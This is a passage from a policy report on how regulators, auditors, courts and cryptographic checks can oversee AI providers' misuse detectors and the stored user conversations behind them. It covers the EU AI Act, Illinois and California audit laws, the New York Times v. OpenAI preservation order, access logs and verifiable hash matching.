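Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, when it can't tell from documents whether the provider is complying or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts to examine the model. They can write their own prompts, so they don't normally need users' conversations.

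The AI Act's confidentiality article binds those officials and experts. They may request only strictly necessary data, must protect it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The article specifically protects trade secrets and source code, while privacy law is the main protection for personal data.

Outside researchers can separately request data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It covers platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. Researchers apply to a national regulator and must show that they are independent of commercial interests, can handle the data securely, and need it to study risks to society. The company can ask for changes if access would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it must propose an alternative, and the regulator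 decides. This improves on the PySyft trials, in which the data owner could refuse any question.

Cen and Alur note that such researchers can look for problems that regulators haven't considered. But Article 40 covers a chatbot only after the Commission designates the service, however popular it is. Researchers would almost certainly still be unable to see the hospital's letters, which reach the model through a business connection.

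### Reporting without a duty to search

US federal law requires online providers to report apparent child abuse material to a national clearing house as soon as reasonably possible after they learn of it, and to preserve the reported material for a year. The law explicitly does not require them to monitor users or search for such material. A provider that scans every upload will therefore have more to report than one that never looks, although both can be following the law.

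The lack of a duty to search also helps prosecutors. The US Constitution restricts searches by the government much more than searches by private companies, and a company that searches on the government's orders may count as the government's agent. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court considered four email attachments that Google's software had matched to known abuse images. Google reported the attachments without any employee viewing them, and an investigator then opened them without a warrant. The court ruled that the investigator had needed one because he saw more than Google had. Other appeals courts had reached the opposite result in similar cases.

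The Wilson ruling matters for providers that promise that none of their staff will read users' content. If a provider reports only that a program found a match, the police may need a judge's permission to see the matched content. That slows an investigation, but it also means a neutral person decides whether the police can see private material because of an automated alert.

### What Illinois and California say about confidential data

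In July 2026, Illinois joined California and New York in regulating the safety practices of large AI developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law is the first in the US to require annual audits by an independent third party. The audits begin in 2028. The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

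The auditor checks whether the developer has published a plan for managing catastrophic risks and is following it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for this check, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the law. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to work on its premises and maintain confidentiality. The developer can't pay more for a favourable result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

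These restrictions exist to protect the developer's trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security and public safety. The law's provisions on audits don't mention users' conversations. An auditor can probably do most of the audit from policies, test results and meeting minutes. But the plan must also cover how the developer identifies and responds to serious incidents, and checking that might well lead the auditor to a customer's transcripts. The law doesn't settle whether those transcripts would be "reasonably necessary".

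Other privacy laws still apply, because the Illinois law expressly leaves duties under other laws in place. A developer may also redact published documents to comply with federal or state law. The auditor's report must describe the kind of information the auditor reviewed, so customers could learn afterwards that someone had seen conversations. A rule requiring the auditor to begin with totals or redacted records would protect customers better, because it would apply before anyone read the conversations.

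California has regulated the auditors instead. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, one on how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law and one creating a public registry of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes the second. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits that bill covers. Auditors must meet independence standards, the public can report misconduct, and the state can investigate auditors and remove them from the registry.

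An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. The official summary of the final law doesn't mention that ban, though the statute may still contain it. The hospital therefore shouldn't rely on registration alone to stop an auditor from revealing its patients' letters, and should put the ban in its contract.

### The New York Times and 20 million conversations

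The copyright case between the New York Times and OpenAI shows what can happen to stored conversations. The newspaper and other publishers accuse OpenAI of using their articles without permission. They wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced for its users, and they worried that OpenAI was deleting some of it.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. This included chats that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The order also covered business customers' API traffic, but not traffic under zero data retention or OpenAI's ChatGPT plans for large companies and universities. Most affected users had no part in the lawsuit that led to the order and no say in the decision.

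OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, and later data from some accounts the publishers had identified.

By then, the two sides were arguing over which conversations OpenAI should hand over. The publishers had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations related to the publishers' work. It argued that more than 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations. The publishers replied that conversations without any of their text were also evidence, because they could help show whether OpenAI's use of the articles was fair.

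In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026. He considered the privacy protections adequate because the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI held and a court order restricted who could see the sample.

The law firm in Baltimore had more success with a similar argument about its emails. But those emails had names attached and included lawyers' confidential advice, and the government that wanted to read them was prosecuting some of the people involved. The ChatGPT conversations had gone through a process to remove names, and the readers would be lawyers and experts in a civil case. These differences make the OpenAI ruling easier to defend, but removing names is imperfect. If the process left an identifying detail in 1% of the sample, 200,000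 conversations would still contain one.

OpenAI had stored these conversations to run its service, but a court could also demand conversations stored to monitor for misuse. In deciding what evidence to demand, courts mainly consider whether it is relevant and whether producing it would be too great a burden. A safety archive could be just as relevant to a copyright case, a divorce or a criminal investigation.

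A promise to delete data after 30 days protects users less than it seems to, because a court can suspend the deletion. The 2025 order applied to new chats for 136 days. Under the same order, a rolling 30-day archive would have grown to 166 days of conversations, more than five times its normal size.

When the customer holds the archive, as in Anthropic's and OpenAI's new systems, a legal demand for it goes to the customer instead of the provider. The publishers would have had to ask thousands of companies separately, which would have made a bulk demand much harder. But someone suing the hospital could still ask it for its 30 days of letters, and would know that they existed. A provider that can detect a pattern with counts or short notes has less to hand over than one that stores the full text.

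The same reasoning applies to auditors. Illinois exempts auditors' notes and working papers from public records requests if the state ends up with them, but that might not stop a court from ordering an auditor to produce them. The developer's right to forbid copying also benefits users, because an auditor can't hand over transcripts it never took away.

### Who watches the watcher?

Bluemke and colleagues call the question of who oversees a trusted inspector the "recursive oversight problem". If a second inspector watches the first but also sees everything and could misuse it, the second inspector needs oversight too.

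Cen and Alur note that auditors in other industries customarily audit one another, and that in some fields government bodies, such as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States, oversee them. The Digital Services Act also limits how many years in a row an auditor may examine the same platform, which makes it harder for the two to grow too close.

The problem is easier to manage if each overseer needs less private information than the one before. The table illustrates this with an invented month at an AI provider.

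| Who is looking | What they see | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Detection software | Every interaction | 10 million interactions |
| Reviewers | The text of flagged interactions | 100 interactions |
| An inspector of the reviewers | Who opened which record, when, and because of which flag | 100 log entries |
| The public | Totals | A few numbers |

Unless something looks wrong, the inspector can check the reviewers without reading anyone's conversations, so adding this layer exposes very little user data. But an inspector who suspects that a reviewer approved a false flag to read a celebrity's chats may have to read some of those chats too.

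Bluemke and colleagues propose output verification as a remedy. Combined with techniques that hide the input, it would let an outside auditor run a targeted test, such as a search for signs of fraud, and confirm that the test ran properly while learning only the result. Small organisations could then audit information that nobody would trust them to hold. Like other proofs, this works only when the auditor knows what to test for.

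### Logs of who read what

The simplest check on reviewers is an access log they can't alter. Anthropic reports that it keeps one for the conversations it stores. An inspector could compare the log with the list of flags. If the detector raised 100 flags but reviewers opened 130 conversations, someone would have to explain the other 30. The inspector could also plant a conversation under a famous name, with nothing in it that should raise a flag, so that anyone who opened it would probably be snooping.

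A log can't show what a reviewer did with the information. A reviewer with a good reason to open a doctor's conversation may recognise a neighbour in it and tell a friend, and the log will show only legitimate access. The log also misses anyone who reads the text by another route, such as an engineer with access to a backup. It won't deter misuse if reviewers know that no one reads it.

The log is easier to trust when someone else holds it, as a customer's cloud company holds the log of Anthropic's key use. A provider could apply the same precaution to its reviewers by regularly sending a hash of its access log to an outside body. The log is private because it shows which accounts have attracted suspicion, so the inspector should normally see codes instead of account names.

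### Published categories and counts

A provider can publish the kinds of behaviour its software looks for. Anthropic has published broad categories for its new scanner, such as cyberattacks and stolen credentials. Customers can then hold the provider to the published list, although publishing it doesn't directly catch anyone. If the hospital received an alert for "criticism of the provider", it would know that the scanner had gone beyond the list.

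The customer might never receive that alert, though. A provider could run a secret rule that reported only to itself, or hide the rule within a broad category. A rule labelled "cyber" could cover both an attempt to break into a bank and a security researcher's ordinary work. More detailed definitions would make the rules clearer, but would also help attackers avoid detection. A reasonable compromise is to publish each category with a plain definition and the date of every change, and show the technical rules only to an inspector.

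Lying about the list may also be illegal. The Illinois law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation. The prohibition could cover a false claim about a bioweapons detector, but probably not a hidden search for complaints about the company, which is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

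Counts of flags and appeals can reveal problems that categories can't. Suppose a provider suspends 200 accounts in a year, 50 of their owners appeal, and 30 win. If the appeals were decided correctly, the provider wrongly suspended at least 15% of the accounts. The true rate could be well above 15%, because some innocent people won't bother to appeal. But it may also be far from the 60% success rate among appeals, because innocent people are more likely to appeal. A sudden rise in successful appeals would be a good reason to inspect the detector.

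Anthropic has published counts of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals. These counts reveal little about privacy because they don't include how many innocent conversations human reviewers read before deciding to take no action. A provider could easily add that number. Counts also omit attacks that the detector missed, and a very small count can identify someone.

### Inspecting the detector

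An independent inspector could check whether the published categories conceal a secret rule. This is straightforward when the rule is a list of words, but many detectors are trained models, and the inspector has to test those because reading their weights won't usually show what they flag. For example, the inspector could write 1,000 varied complaints about the provider and see whether the detector flags any. If it flags none, the inspector can be 95% confident that it would flag fewer than about 0.3% of similar complaints.

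The inspection wouldn't rule out a detector trained to react only to one journalist's name. It also covers only one version, so someone would have to repeat it after every update.

METR's access to Anthropic's detector designs is closer to this kind of inspection than Apple's publication of its server software, which provides evidence about privacy but not about a misuse detector. Customers would learn more about OpenAI's scanner from a named inspector's report on the version now in use than from Tetali's general argument that outsiders can audit such systems.

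### Proving what is on a secret list

Cryptography can provide some assurance about a list that must stay secret. In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) studied systems that match people's files against a secret list of known child abuse images, as Apple's abandoned plan would have done. They separate the worry that the list might contain the wrong items from the worry that the software might do something other than what the company claims.

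Their protocols allow three kinds of check:

- Outside groups can certify that they approve the list. A certificate would have given users some evidence for Apple's promise to use only entries from at least two child-protection organisations.
- The company can prove that a particular lawful item is not on the list, without revealing what is. A human rights group could ask about a well-known protest photograph.
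- Users whose files match by mistake eventually receive a notification. The delay leaves time to investigate before a real offender learns of the match.

Scheffler and colleagues describe the protocols as practical, efficient and compatible with existing matching systems, but acknowledge that technology alone can't fully resolve either concern. If a government pressured all the certifying groups, they could approve a list containing political images, and the certificate would still be valid. A proof that one photograph is not on the list doesn't rule out thousands of others that nobody asked about. The software could also use a second, undisclosed list.

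Most AI misuse detectors don't work from a list, so the first two checks don't transfer directly. A provider could offer similar checks by publishing a cryptographic commitment to its detector and having outside groups approve that version. It could then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the approved detector doesn't flag a particular lawful text, such as a letter about an overdose. These proofs take so much computation that this might currently be practical only for a small classifier. No major AI provider appears to offer them for its misuse detectors.

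Notifying people about mistakes is much easier to adopt, because a provider can start without new cryptography. If a reviewer opened the doctor's conversation and found nothing wrong, the provider could tell her a month later that someone had read it and why. She could then complain if the reason made no sense, which she couldn't do from a count in an annual report. Her patients would find out only if the hospital told them.
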